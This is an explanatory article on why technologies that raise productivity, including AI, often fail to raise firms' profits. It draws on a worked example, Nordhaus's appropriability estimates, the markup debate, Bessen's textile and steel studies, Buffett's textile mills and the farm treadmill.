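# When New Technology Raises Output but Not Profits: Historical Precedents, the Internet Era and AI

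## What does it mean to gain capacity and fail to earn from it?

A productivity shock is a large and fairly sudden rise in what the same people and equipment can produce. Spinning machines, tractors, electric motors, office computers and the internet each caused one in some part of the economy, and artificial intelligence is now changing how much software and office work one person can do. Over the long run such shocks make countries richer, but their effect on the firms that adopt the new technology is much less certain. Many firms have produced far more than before without earning more, and some have closed while their industry's output was still rising.

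A made-up example shows how a firm can gain capacity and fail to earn from it. The firm has ten staff, each earning $8,000 a month. They do 100 jobs a month, such as tax returns or translations, and customers pay $1,000 for each.

### The terms

Revenue is price times quantity, here $100,000 a month. Profit is revenue minus costs. Wages are the only cost in the example, so profit is $20,000 a month.

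Capacity is the most a firm could produce with the people and equipment it has. The Federal Reserve's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology* defines a plant's capacity as the greatest output it can sustain on a realistic work schedule, after normal downtime, if it can get the materials it needs. The firm's staff are fully busy, so its capacity is 100 jobs.

Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour worked. Output here means the quantity of goods and services, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics explains in *Office of Productivity and Technology*, so a fall in price does not by itself lower output. The Bureau also publishes total factor productivity, which compares output with the combined input of labour, capital, energy, materials and services.

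Now the firm gets a tool that doubles what each worker can finish, from 10 jobs a month to 20, which immediately raises its capacity to 200. If the firm still sells 100 jobs and keeps all ten people, productivity does not change, because output per hour counts idle hours at work too. If it keeps only five, output per hour doubles and the labour cost of a job drops from $800 to $400. The firm then makes a profit of $60,000, as long as no rival has the tool and the price holds.

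Then the rivals get it too, and the price falls to $500. Pass-through, the share of a cost saving that reaches customers as lower prices, depends heavily on how many firms make the saving. According to RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for Britain's competition authority, a saving that only one firm makes does not change the price in a perfectly competitive market. An industry-wide saving lowers the price, and in many models the effect grows with competition. Empirical evidence is limited, though some of it supports the idea that industry-wide savings reach customers more fully than one firm's savings.

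In the example, the firm saves $400 a job and cuts its price by $500, so pass-through is 125 per cent. RBB Economics notes that pass-through can exceed 100 per cent when the demand curve has a certain shape or when costs per unit fall with scale. At exactly 100 per cent, the price would be $600, and the firm would still earn $20,000 with five staff and 100 sales. The extra $100 price cut reduces that profit to $10,000. If all ten staff stay, the firm loses $30,000 a month.

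Whether lower prices bring in enough new business depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity sold for each 1 per cent fall in price. For a change as large as a halving, the percentages depend on whether they are measured from the old or the new level, so revenue is an easier test. At an elasticity of one, halving the price doubles sales and leaves revenue unchanged. The firm then sells 200 jobs at $500 for $100,000, all ten staff have work, and profit returns to $20,000. If it sells 250 jobs, which implies an elasticity of about 1.3, it needs 12.5 workers and makes a $25,000 profit.

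| Situation | Price | Jobs sold | Staff | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | $1,000 | 100 | 10 | $20,000 |
| Only this firm has it, all staff stay | $1,000 | 100 | 10 | $20,000 |
| Only this firm has it, half the staff go | $1,000 | 100 | 5 | $60,000 |
| Rivals have it, half the staff go | $500 | 100 | 5 | $10,000 |
| Rivals have it, all staff stay | $500 | 100 | 10 | –$30,000 |
| Rivals have it, sales double | $500 | 200 | 10 | $20,000 |
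| Rivals have it, sales rise to 250 | $500 | 250 | 12.5 | $25,000 |

Customers gain in every row where the price falls. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay. The original 100 customers, who were willing to pay $1,000, together gain $50,000 a month. Newcomers gain less each, since some of them value a job at barely more than $500. If demand has an elasticity of one at every price, customers gain about $69,000 a month in total, while the firm's profit does not change.

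### Three ways to fail

To monetise capacity is to turn it into revenue that exceeds its cost. One reason a firm may fail to do this is that nobody buys the extra output. A tax firm's ten staff may now be able to prepare 200 returns, while its customers still have only 100 to file. The firm is working properly, but it has no buyers for the other 100. Dismissing five people would raise its profit by cutting the cost of the original 100 returns, but the added capacity would still go unused.

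Another firm may find the buyers, but only at a lower price. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994) explain in *The Three Faces of IT Value* why this should be the normal case for a technology that anyone can buy. If profits rise above the cost of capital, other firms enter and push prices down, so an input available to every competitor may be very productive and still give none of them a lasting advantage. Firms keep the gain only where there is a barrier to entry, such as a patent, economies of scale, a distinctive product or privileged access to a scarce resource.

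Firms buy the technology anyway because refusing it would be worse. In the example, a firm that refuses the tool after its rivals have it sells 100 jobs at $500 each with ten staff and loses $30,000. If it adopts the tool and cuts staff, it earns $10,000. So every firm adopts, and their combined profit is half what it was when none of them had the tool. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models the same logic formally. Each firm expects to win market share by automating more than its rivals, but all of them automate equally and the gains cancel. In the model, better AI widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be efficient. This result is about firms' incentives, and consumers could still be better off because cheaper goods mean each dollar buys more.

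Computers provide some evidence of this. In a study of 367 large American firms from 1988 to 1992, Hitt and Brynjolfsson found that an extra dollar of computer capital was associated with about 87 cents of extra output a year, compared with less than nine cents for other capital. They found no link between computer capital and return on assets or equity, and only a faint negative link with shareholder returns, which came from a single year, 1990. They estimated that falling computer prices created $4.1 billion in value for consumers that year.

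The evidence that profits did not rise is the weakest part of that finding. The economists calculated that, if the productivity estimates were right, computers should have added about 0.7 percentage points a year to return on assets. Their profit regression had a standard error of 0.95 points, too large to detect an effect of that size. The study is consistent with the theory, but it cannot rule out that computers modestly raised profits for the firms that bought them.

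Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the bank JPMorgan Chase, made a similar argument on a call with analysts on 14 July 2026. He said that some units had cut staff by 30 to 40 per cent through AI, as Cyber Daily reported in *AI eliminated 30–40% of staff in some JPMorgan units, says CEO* (2026). He did not expect margins to grow as a result. "You don't uniquely benefit from AI," he said, according to The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*, adding that otherwise two decades of computerisation would have taken margins to 80 per cent. His argument matches the $500 row of the table. But his view on margins is a forecast, made in answer to a question about when expenses would stop growing so fast. The bank had also just reported a quarterly profit of more than $21 billion, up 41 per cent, helped by a large gain on its investment in Visa.

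The BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, compared whole sectors and found no correlation between how much of a sector's work generative AI could automate and the change in its profit margins since the launch of ChatGPT. Margins stagnated or fell in finance, technology and media, where the potential for automation was highest. Comparing sectors is less precise than comparing firms, and many things besides AI affect the margins of banks and media companies.

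The remaining obstacle is inside the firm, where faster tasks do not become more finished output. Fortune (2026) gave the example of a meeting, where two people still have to find a time and turn up however fast AI makes the research and drafting. Suppose each job takes 16 hours, half for drafting and half for meetings and checks, and AI doubles the speed of drafting only. A job now takes 12 hours, so ten staff who used to finish 100 jobs a month can finish 133, rather than the 200 they could finish if all the work went twice as fast. If every job also needs approval from one partner who has no time to approve more than 100, they still finish 100 and, strictly speaking, capacity has not risen. From outside, such a bottleneck is easy to confuse with a lack of buyers because sales are flat and some staff have less to do, but a bottleneck leaves customers waiting. The firm then needs to reorganise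 the work, because a price cut or sales campaign would not help.

### What a firm can do about it

A firm in this position can respond in four broad ways. It can cut staff, which saves $40,000 a month in the example, whatever the price. It can try to sell more of the same service, which raises profit only if demand is elastic enough or the firm takes customers from its rivals. It can move the freed workers to new work in another market. With the price at $500 and sales stuck at 100, the five spare staff would have to bring in $50,000 a month from that work to restore the old profit, though anything above $40,000 would be better than dismissing them. Or it can leave the market by closing, selling the business, or dropping the service. Leaving makes most sense once the price seems likely to stay below $400, the labour cost of a job even with the tool.

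Large firms combine these approaches. JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026) reports that in 2025 the bank shrank its operations and support staff, added people who deal with clients and, in its consumer bank, raised the number of accounts per operations employee by 6 per cent. For 2026 it had found about $600 million of savings in technology, some of them from AI, and was putting $1.2 billion more into major projects. The bank was cutting in some areas and spending the savings in others, so its total headcount would be a poor measure of either.

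The consultancy McKinsey argues that companies that get productivity gains before their competitors can widen their margins for a while, reinvest the money and lower the industry's costs on their own terms, though the advantage fades as adoption spreads. In the example, this is the period when the firm earns $60,000 a month. The length of that period determines whether the tool was a good investment, even if the final price is the same.

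### Builders and users

The firm in the example uses a technology that someone else built, and the two can fare very differently. A builder spends money before it knows how much demand there will be, so its typical risk is unsold capacity. A user can usually buy what it needs over time, and competition from other users is the bigger threat. Some firms are both builders and users.

The example so far has assumed that the tool is free. If its maker charges $2,000 a month per worker, the five-person firm selling at $500 pays $10,000 a month, and all its profit goes to the maker. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, described the cost of running AI models as trivial through the end of 2026 but expected it to accelerate, The Next Web reported. Tanguy Catlin said on a McKinsey podcast that when all competitors can buy a technology, the surplus usually goes to customers and service providers.

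*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models one company that supplies an AI model and several that build products on it. In this setup, cheaper computing always raises the supplier's profit and consumer surplus. The client firms' profits fall while the cost of computing is above a certain threshold, partly because the supplier may respond to lower costs by charging them more, and rise once it is below. A supplier can also lose while its customers gain, as when a railway company goes bankrupt but the farmers along its line ship their grain more cheaply than ever. Estimates of how much of the gains innovators keep vary, but the returns to using a technology are a poor guide to the returns to building it.

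### What "survive" could mean

A common account of the internet era is that firms survived by adapting, which meant finding new products, customers or ways of charging. McKinsey gives similar advice on AI, describing cost savings as a temporary lead and new products and business models as the route to growth.

The example shows how that account could look right but be wrong. Suppose the lower price does not increase total demand, and half the firms close. Each remaining firm now sells 200 jobs at $500, keeps ten staff busy and earns $20,000. Anyone who looks only at those firms will find healthy businesses and may well credit their strategy, even though all they did was stay open while others closed. The industry has changed through selection, the replacement or disappearance of firms, and hardly at all through adaptation. To distinguish the two, we need information about the firms that closed.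 The evidence on whether selection or adaptation dominated in the internet era is mixed.

It also requires deciding what has to survive. A company can last as a legal entity after selling all its original businesses, and a brand can outlive its company if a buyer wants the name. Investors can lose nearly all their money in a business that is still operating, and jobs can disappear while the share price recovers. When the firm in the example cuts to five staff and earns $10,000 at the new price, the company and its name survive, but half the jobs and half the owners' profit are gone.

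## Who has usually kept the gains from new technology?

In the example of the ten-person firm, customers got most of the benefit once every rival had the tool. We can judge how typical that is by comparing the total value of an innovation with the part kept by the business behind it. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) attempts this comparison for American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001, and estimates that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the gains. The estimate rests on a simple model and some strong assumptions, and it covers only one kind of profit.

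### Nordhaus's model

Schumpeterian profit is profit from innovation above the normal return for investing and taking risk. If a company spends $1 billion on research and earns back that money plus a normal return, its Schumpeterian profit is zero.

In Nordhaus's model, every firm in a competitive industry uses the same method, and the price equals the cost, say $100 a unit. Then an inventor finds a way to make the product for $90. The share of the saving that the inventor keeps is α, the appropriability ratio. If α is 20 per cent, the price falls to $92, so the inventor gets $2 a unit and customers save $8. The new price is P₁ = C₁ + α(C₀ − C₁), where C₀ is the old cost and C₁ the new one. The inventor's total profit is roughly α times the percentage fall in cost times the industry's sales, or $20 million a year on annual sales of $1 billion.

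The inventor's share then shrinks, because patents expire, rivals copy the method and better products appear. Nordhaus assumes it decays at a steady rate, λ, so after θ years the inventor keeps αe^(−λθ) of the saving. If λ is 8 per cent a year, the inventor's $2 falls to about $1.34 after five years and 90 cents after ten, and customers gain the difference.

Most industries have a stream of innovations, so new profits arrive while old ones wear away. Let μ be the margin, the gap between price and cost as a share of cost, and let h be the rate of productivity growth. Over a year the margin loses λμ to imitation and gains αh from new innovations. It also gains a small amount, μh, because the cost on which the percentage depends has fallen. The margin stops changing when λμ = αh + μh. Solving for μ, and using stars for the steady values, gives:

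μ* = αh* / (λ − h*)

Faster innovation therefore raises the margin, and faster copying lowers it. The formula holds only if λ is larger than h*, because otherwise the margin would never reach a steady level.

In Nordhaus's illustration, α is 20 per cent, productivity grows by 1.8 per cent a year and λ is 8 per cent, so the steady margin is 0.2 × 0.018 / (0.08 − 0.018), or 5.8 per cent. If λ were 20 per cent, the margin would be about 2 per cent. He also simulated an industry in which innovations came in irregular bursts. The margin there averaged 4.3 per cent, jumping after each big invention and then shrinking until the next one.

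### What he estimated

Nobody can observe α directly, so Nordhaus inferred it by checking whether capital's income, relative to total costs, was higher in periods when productivity grew faster. If innovators kept most of the value they created, this margin should have been much higher in those periods, but it was only slightly higher. Eight versions of the calculation put α between about 6 and 10 per cent, and he settled on 7 per cent.

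He combined this with a λ of 20 per cent. At those rates, an innovation that saves $10 a unit earns the innovator 70 cents a unit in the first year, 26 cents after five years and 9 cents after ten. Everyone else keeps the rest for as long as the method remains in use. Nordhaus then added up the future gains, assuming 3 per cent annual economic growth and a 10 per cent discount rate, and estimated that innovators keep 2.2 per cent of the total. His estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent. Schumpeterian profits made up about 3.8 per cent of corporate profits over the period and added roughly 0.2 percentage points to the annual return on capital.

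Nordhaus concludes that most of the other 98 per cent reached consumers through lower prices, although the calculation does not show where it went. Since most consumers also work, this is hard to separate from a rise in real wages, or what their pay can buy.

Nordhaus assumed the decay rate and did not measure it. He based the 20 per cent on data about how long patent holders go on renewing their patents, while other estimates for research and development ran from 10 to 25 per cent. His data could not pin down α and λ together, so he recalculated α for several values of λ:

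| Assumed decay a year (λ) | Share kept in the first year (α) | Schumpeterian profits as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5–5.2% | 0.2–0.8% |
| 20% | 5.9–10.4% | 0.4–0.7% |
| 30% | 9.9–15.7% | 0.5–0.7% |
| 40% | 13.7–20.9% | 0.5–0.7% |

The estimate of α, innovators' initial share, varies widely from row to row, but total profits hardly change. If imitation is faster, innovators must start with a larger share to earn the same profits. The 7 per cent estimate therefore depends on the 20 per cent rate of imitation, while the finding that these profits came to less than 1 per cent of output is more robust.

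In principle, a dynamic version of the model, which follows margins from one year to the next, could estimate the decay rate. But it produced negative rates, which would mean that profits from old innovations grow with age, and its values for α varied wildly. Nordhaus blamed the business cycle, in which productivity and profits rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to innovation, and dropped that version. The same cycle could distort the year-by-year estimates that he kept. Ten-year averages smooth out much of it, and they gave a somewhat higher α of 9 to 10 per cent.

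His method counts only the profits that move with productivity growth. If a technology gives a company a high, steady margin for decades, whether productivity is growing quickly or slowly, the method misses it. Foreign innovations also make the estimates less reliable, since they can raise American productivity without adding to American profits. The estimates are therefore better evidence that the average share was small than that it was 2 per cent rather than, say, 5.

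### The internet boom and the alchemist fallacy

Nordhaus used his estimate to test whether the share prices of the late 1990s made sense. He assumed that computers, software and communications made up 5 per cent of a $10 trillion economy and that their productivity had begun to grow by 15 per cent a year, which would create about $75 billion of new value in the first year. If the companies kept 90 per cent of such gains and lost little of that share to imitators, their market value should have risen by $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 7 per cent, it should have risen by $410 billion.

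The paper is inconsistent about the first of these cases. The main text gives the share as 90 per cent, but the next paragraph and the footnote listing the assumptions use half. The NBER, which published the paper, uses 90 per cent in its summary, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), as does the economics writer Harford in *It's tough turning ideas into gold* (2015). Scaling up the $410 billion in proportion gives about $5.3 trillion at 90 per cent and $2.9 trillion at half, so 90 per cent fits the total better. This check is rough because the answer also depends on the decay rate in the optimistic case, which Nordhaus describes only as low. Both shares are many times larger than his estimate for the economy as a whole.

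Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the estimates to major industries and blamed the bubble on the fallacy in the title. An alchemist who finds an easy way to turn lead into gold may expect to grow rich at the current price of gold, but gold will become cheap once anyone can make it. Harford draws a parallel with glass. Venice kept its glassmakers on the island of Murano and forbade them to leave the state on pain of death, and the people who knew the secret prospered while it held. Some glassmakers left anyway, the method spread, and glass is now cheap enough to throw away after one use. Harford puts the share of value that American corporations kept from 1948 to 2001 at 3.7 per cent, which is higher than the 2004 estimate but leads to the same conclusion.

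Nordhaus made this argument after the crash, so it is an explanation of the bubble rather than a prediction. It also applies an economy-wide average to one unusual sector. He thought the sector's own share was, if anything, lower, because firms could enter easily and information costs a lot to produce and very little to copy. Three industries at the centre of the boom together lost $8 billion in 2000 and were still losing money in 2002. But losses in a slump are weak evidence about profits over the following decades, and a sector that keeps 7 per cent of the value it creates on average can still contain a company that keeps half.

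### Computers in large firms

Nordhaus's innovators are mainly those who build a technology or use it first. The closest evidence on ordinary users is the study by Hitt and Brynjolfsson, which found that computers raised large firms' output but had no visible effect on their profits. *Productivity without Profit?* (Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 1996) repeated the analysis with 370 firms and again found that computers raised productivity and benefited consumers but did not raise profits above the normal level.

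The size of the output gain is puzzling, because a well-run firm should keep buying computers until the last dollar spent only covers its cost. Yet the 1994 study found a net gain even after allowing 34 cents a year in financing and lost value for each dollar of computers. The data left out peripherals such as printers, and the economists warned that computer projects can bring heavy maintenance costs later. If firms were bearing costs that the data missed, part of the apparent gain was never available as profit, however little competition they faced.

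The estimate that computers created $4.1 billion of consumer surplus in 1990 depends partly on theory. Hitt and Brynjolfsson calculated how much the sampled firms gained from the fall in computer prices, using the area under the firms' demand curve between the old price and the new one. They then relied on a theoretical result that firms in a competitive industry pass such gains on to their customers. The $4.1 billion is therefore a reasonable measure of the gains that computer makers passed on to the firms that bought from them, but it does not independently show that those firms passed the gains on to their customers.

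The profit tests were too imprecise to settle this. Computers, firm size, industry and year together explained only 6 to 22 per cent of the differences in performance between firms, against about 95 per cent of the differences in output. Hitt and Brynjolfsson therefore tried the stock market's valuation of each firm as another measure. Firms with more computers had higher valuations in all four versions of this test, but the link was statistically significant in only one. Advertising was clearly linked to higher valuations in both versions that included it. That fits their theory, since rivals can buy computers more easily than they can copy a well-known brand. However, they treated the test as exploratory, and fewer than half of the firms in the sample reported their advertising.

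In a 1991 book on banking, Steiner and Teixeira found that information technology created enormous value but also let in new competitors and radically lowered prices. No bank could keep the gains from cash machines, for example, because its competitors could eventually install them too.

### Firms that keep more

Some industries do much better than the average. Nordhaus says pharmaceutical companies appear to keep a substantial part of the value of their new products, sometimes even after patents expire. He puts farming at the other extreme, because its productivity grew very fast without making farmers or the makers of their equipment especially profitable. NBER's summary attributes the drug companies' success to strong patents on well-defined products. Such a patent raises α and lowers λ, because rivals cannot legally sell the same drug for years. In Nordhaus's illustration, raising α from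 20 to 50 per cent lifts the steady margin from 5.8 to 14.5 per cent, but he does not estimate the drug companies' actual share.

Economists have also written a lot about whether a minority of firms in many industries has been keeping more of the gains since about 1980, mostly by studying markups. A markup is the ratio of a product's price to its marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. Companies rarely publish marginal costs, so economists estimate them from spending on something that a firm can adjust quickly, such as materials. Suppose that using 1 per cent more materials yields 0.6 per cent more output. A firm without pricing power would then spend 60 per cent of its revenue on materials. A firm that spends only 50 per cent has a markup of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2, so its price is 20 per cent above marginal cost.

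De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, applied this method to American listed companies and found that the average price rose from 21 per cent above marginal cost in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. The median markup did not change. A small group of firms raised their markups sharply, and sales shifted towards firms whose markups were already high. The average profit rate, after overheads and the cost of capital, rose from about 1 per cent of sales to 8 per cent. De Loecker and colleagues link these findings to the work of Autor and colleagues on "superstar" firms, large companies that take a growing share of their markets while paying a smaller part of their income in wages.

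If this is right, the firms at the top have kept far more than Nordhaus's average suggests. But the size of the rise in markups is in dispute. In a comment on the article, Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) found that the article's code dropped 27 per cent of the observations, which the text did not mention. Most of these came from companies that did not report selling and administrative costs separately, such as Ford, Citigroup and Delta Air Lines. These companies tend to have lower markups, and the gap has widened over time, so leaving them out made the average markup rise faster.

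With those companies restored, the average rises slowly until 2008 and then jumps, and almost all of the increase comes from finance and insurance. Much of that increase is an artifact of how the database treats interest. The database counts the interest a lender receives as sales but usually doesn't count the interest the lender pays as a direct cost. This gives the mortgage company Fannie Mae an estimated markup of 2,130 per cent in 2016. Outside finance, the average markup was a little under 1.30 in the mid-1980s and had reached only about 1.35 by 2016.

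De Loecker and colleagues replied that these results came entirely from outliers in the drug industry. The outliers are small firms that report costs but negligible sales, according to the abstract of their reply, reproduced on the Japanese economics blog himaginary (2025). Benkard and colleagues answered that removing the whole drug industry makes little difference, and that the reply had removed only the industry's low-markup firms. That answer is persuasive on this point, since outliers in one industry cannot drive a result that holds without that industry. However, looking only at successful drug companies overstates how profitable the industry is, because many small firms spend money on research and have almost nothing to sell.

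*Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the method and shows that the problem extends beyond one dataset, and how much the estimates depend on technical choices. In American manufacturing between 1970 and 2010, markups nearly double in estimates that use labour as the adjustable input and fall by half in those that use materials, although in theory the two should agree. Among listed companies, markups rise from 1.19 to 1.45 between 1950 and 2016 when the calculation includes only direct production costs, but only from 1.15 to 1.17 when it adds selling and administrative costs. Fernald and colleagues treat the markup as a residual, meaning whatever the rest of the calculation leaves unexplained, so any mistake about technology ends up in it.

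A firm can also have a high markup without making a high profit. Another copy of a software program costs almost nothing, for example, but the first version may have cost millions. In Fernald and colleagues' formula, returns to scale (average cost divided by marginal cost) divided by the markup equals one minus the profit share of revenue. A firm with a markup of 1.25 and returns to scale of 1.25 makes no profit above the normal return. If its returns to scale are 1.15, it keeps 8 per cent of revenue as profit above that return. The profit rate reported by De Loecker and colleagues is therefore more relevant to who keeps the gains than their markups are, though they acknowledge that it is also hard to measure.

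Even a real rise in profits need not come from technology. De Loecker and colleagues take no position in their 2020 article on what caused the trend, and mention weaker antitrust enforcement as a leading explanation alongside technological change. A company that raises its prices after buying its main rival has gained market power without inventing anything. Data on market concentration do not settle the question either. An industry may become more concentrated because competition has weakened, or because competition is working and more efficient firms are winning customers, as Basu points out in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?* (2019). Measured concentration also depends on how the market is defined. *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), from the think tank ITIF, reports research in which concentration is lower, or falling, once markets include only close substitutes.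 It also calculates that concentration in industrial categories is much lower after allowing for imports.

Despite their different headline numbers, the two sides agree that the upper tail of markups has grown and that sales have moved towards high-markup firms. Benkard and colleagues find an increase in the top tenth about half as large as in the original study. In a later review, *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, De Loecker and Eeckhout still maintain that markups and profit rates have risen, and attribute much of the increase in markups to this shift in sales. The two sides disagree about markups within existing firms, which Benkard and colleagues find fell on average outside finance. De Loecker and colleagues find that they rose, but even in their results most firms saw no increase in markups and lost market share.

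## Which earlier industries produced far more without earning more?

Cotton mills, steelworks, car factories, farms and banks all had long periods in which output per worker rose greatly. Rivals could usually buy the same machines, so competition passed much of the saving on to customers. The industries fared differently mainly because lower prices increased sales more in some than in others. In the nineteenth century, people found so many new uses for cheap cloth that the mills kept hiring for generations. By the 1960s, people no longer found enough new uses to keep the mills hiring, and a mill could buy better looms year after year without earning more.

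### Cotton, steel and cars

An American weaver in 1802 worked a single handloom. A century later, a weaver tended seven or eight power looms and made more than 25 times as much cloth in an hour, according to *More Machines or Better Machines?* (Bessen 2008). *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) gives a 98 per cent reduction in the labour needed for a yard of cloth, which would mean a fiftyfold gain. Yet factory weaving jobs rose over the century, because the cheaper cloth sold in much greater quantities.

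Bessen (2017), in *Automation and Jobs*, uses a simple model to explain why this lasted so long and then stopped. Labour is the industry's only cost, as in the ten-person firm. If a worker makes A yards an hour and earns a wage of w, a yard costs w/A, and competition pushes the price, p, down to that cost. The labour the industry needs, L, is the quantity sold, D(p), divided by A:

L = D(p) / A, where p = w / A

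If labour productivity, A, rises by 1 per cent, the price falls by about 1 per cent and sales rise by ε per cent, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Each yard takes 1 per cent less labour, so employment changes by ε − 1 per cent. Employment grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one. Faster productivity growth speeds up either change.

The elasticity changes because people value some uses of cloth more than others. A first set of clothes is worth much more to a buyer than curtains, and people buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. Suppose the uses are spread evenly in value between nothing and $10 a yard. At $8, people buy cloth for the top 20 per cent of uses. A 10 per cent price cut, to $7.20, extends that to 28 per cent, so sales rise by 40 per cent. If labour per yard also falls by 10 per cent, the mills need 26 per cent more labour. At $2,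 people already buy for 80 per cent of uses, so the same percentage cuts in price and labour per yard raise sales by only 2.5 per cent, and the mills need about 8 per cent less labour.

Bessen proves that for several common distributions of value, including the normal and lognormal, the elasticity of demand is above one when the price is high and below one when it is low. In a shorter account of the work, Bessen points out that the average American adult had one set of clothes in the early nineteenth century, and that most people had full closets by the middle of the twentieth.

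Fitting a lognormal version to American data gives these elasticities at the start and end of each series:

| Industry | Start | Elasticity | End | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 1810 | 2.13 | 1995 | 0.02 |
| Steel | 1860 | 3.49 | 1982 | 0.16 |
| Cars and trucks | 1910 | 6.77 | 2007 | 0.15 |

Steel consumption grew rapidly after American producers adopted the Bessemer process in 1856, as did car sales after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913. In textiles, steel and cars, employment rose for decades and then fell. American makers of broadwoven cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, while employment in steel fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen attributes 71 per cent of the textile job losses between 1950 and 2011, and 80 per cent of those in steel, to productivity growing faster than demand. After 1995, this explains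 only about a third of the textile losses. Most of the rest came from the collapse of American clothing makers, the mills' customers, under foreign competition.

Though the model is about jobs, it also applies to earnings. If the price is w/A, the industry's revenue equals its wage bill. At a given wage, revenue therefore grows with productivity while demand is elastic and shrinks once demand becomes inelastic. No firm earns more than a normal return at either stage. In the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. If prices tracked productivity, spending on cloth, measured in hours of wages, more than tripled.

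Prices closely tracked productivity. Bessen compared output per hour with the ratio of wages to price and found a correlation of 0.98 for textiles and 0.88 for steel, where rising energy and material costs broke the link after 1974. This is good evidence that customers received the productivity gains roughly in proportion, but weaker evidence about profits, because an industry with a steady 20 per cent margin would also show a high correlation.

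British factory owners made huge profits from mechanised weaving in the early nineteenth century, but workers did not share in them, according to the MIT Stone Center (2026). Handloom weavers outnumbered all cotton factory workers until 1833, so the owners of power looms spent years competing partly against people who worked by hand. This is close to the case in the earlier table where only one firm has the tool. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) recounts that spinning machines had earlier made yarn cheap while weaving was still manual, which increased demand for weavers and raised their wages. Weavers thus received part of the gain from cheap spinning, until power looms took over their work too.

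Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, reports that his curves explain at least 98 per cent of the variation in consumption per person. However, a flexible curve will usually fit two series that both rise smoothly for a century. Bessen also measures prices against wages, so his elasticities mix the effect of cheaper cloth with that of higher pay. Finally, all three industries he studied became enormous. A product that got much cheaper but still found few buyers would not be in the sample, so the long period of growth may be less typical than it looks.

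### The Berkshire Hathaway mills

In 1965, when American textile employment was already falling, the investor Warren Buffett took control of Berkshire Hathaway, a textile company in New Bedford, Massachusetts. Over the previous nine years the company had sold $530 million of goods and lost $10 million. Buffett closed the mills in 1985. *Warren Buffett's 1985 Shareholder Letter*, written early the next year, explains why two decades of sensible-looking investment had not saved them.

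Managers regularly proposed new machinery that would lower the cost of making cloth. By standard return-on-investment tests, these proposals usually looked better than putting the same money into Berkshire's highly profitable candy and newspaper businesses. But many American and foreign competitors were buying similar equipment. Once enough of them had it, their lower costs led to lower prices across the industry, and every mill had more money invested for the same poor return. Buffett compares this to a parade where standing on tiptoe helps one spectator see better but stops helping once everyone does it.

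Berkshire paid $5,000 each for some looms in 1981. Suppose each loom saved $1,000 a year in wages. At the current price of cloth, it would return 20 per cent a year, better than most investments. But once other mills had the same loom, the price of cloth would fall by the amount of the saving, and the buyer would earn what it did before with $5,000 more tied up. As with the ten-person firm, refusing would be worse, because a mill without the loom would earn $1,000 a year less. The calculation is therefore right for a mill that has decided to stay in textiles, but it leaves out the option of closing and investing the $5,000 elsewhere.

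Burlington Industries, the largest American textile company, instead stayed in cloth. It spent about $3 billion on plant and equipment between 1964 and 1985, and its sales rose from $1.2 billion to $2.8 billion. Consumer prices more than tripled, however, so real sales fell. Its split-adjusted share price rose from $60 to $68, leaving each share with about a third of its former purchasing power. Buffett thought Burlington's individual decisions were probably quite rational, given its commitment to the business.

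Berkshire's machinery had cost about $13 million, but it brought in $163,122 at auction, less than the cost of selling it. Nobody would buy the 1981 looms at $50, so they were sold for scrap at $26 each. Machines that still worked well were almost worthless because the world already had too much capacity to make the same goods.

Buffett's explanation is weak evidence in some respects, because it is one owner's account of his own mistake and gives no figures for any of the proposals he rejected or accepted. He also attributes much of the trouble to foreign mills that paid a small fraction of the American minimum wage. New looms could not have closed that gap, so the loom race alone may not have ruined Berkshire's mills. This does not contradict Bessen's finding that trade caused only a minority of the job losses before the mid-1990s, because a foreign rival can hold down the price of cloth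 without selling much of it in America. Berkshire's candy business, whose customers preferred its brand, earned $29 million before tax in 1985, while textiles lost $2.4 million.

The company itself did very well. In 1967 Buffett bought an insurer with cash from the mills, which came partly from earnings and partly from running down inventory and equipment. Berkshire then grew into a large holding company. Decades later, he wrote that the doomed textile business had not been a death knell and that "we simply adapted" (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2016). The company adapted by moving its owners' money elsewhere. The mills never found a new market, and the operation, which had once employed more than 1,000 people, closed. By the count Buffett cites, about 250 other American textile mills had closed since 1980, and few of them are remembered for adapting successfully.

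### The farm treadmill

Farmers face the same problem in a purer form, because one farm's wheat is much like another's and no single farm can affect the price. In 1958 the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described the result as a treadmill.

Suppose every farm spends $45,000 a year to grow 10,000 bushels of wheat, which sell for $5 each, so each farmer earns $5,000. Then a new seed raises the harvest to 11,000 bushels at the same cost. The first few farmers to plant it double their income to $10,000, because they are too few to move the price. Weltagrarbericht, the website of an international assessment of agriculture, describes this windfall for early adopters in its summary of Cochrane's theory. Their neighbours see the higher income and plant the new seed too.

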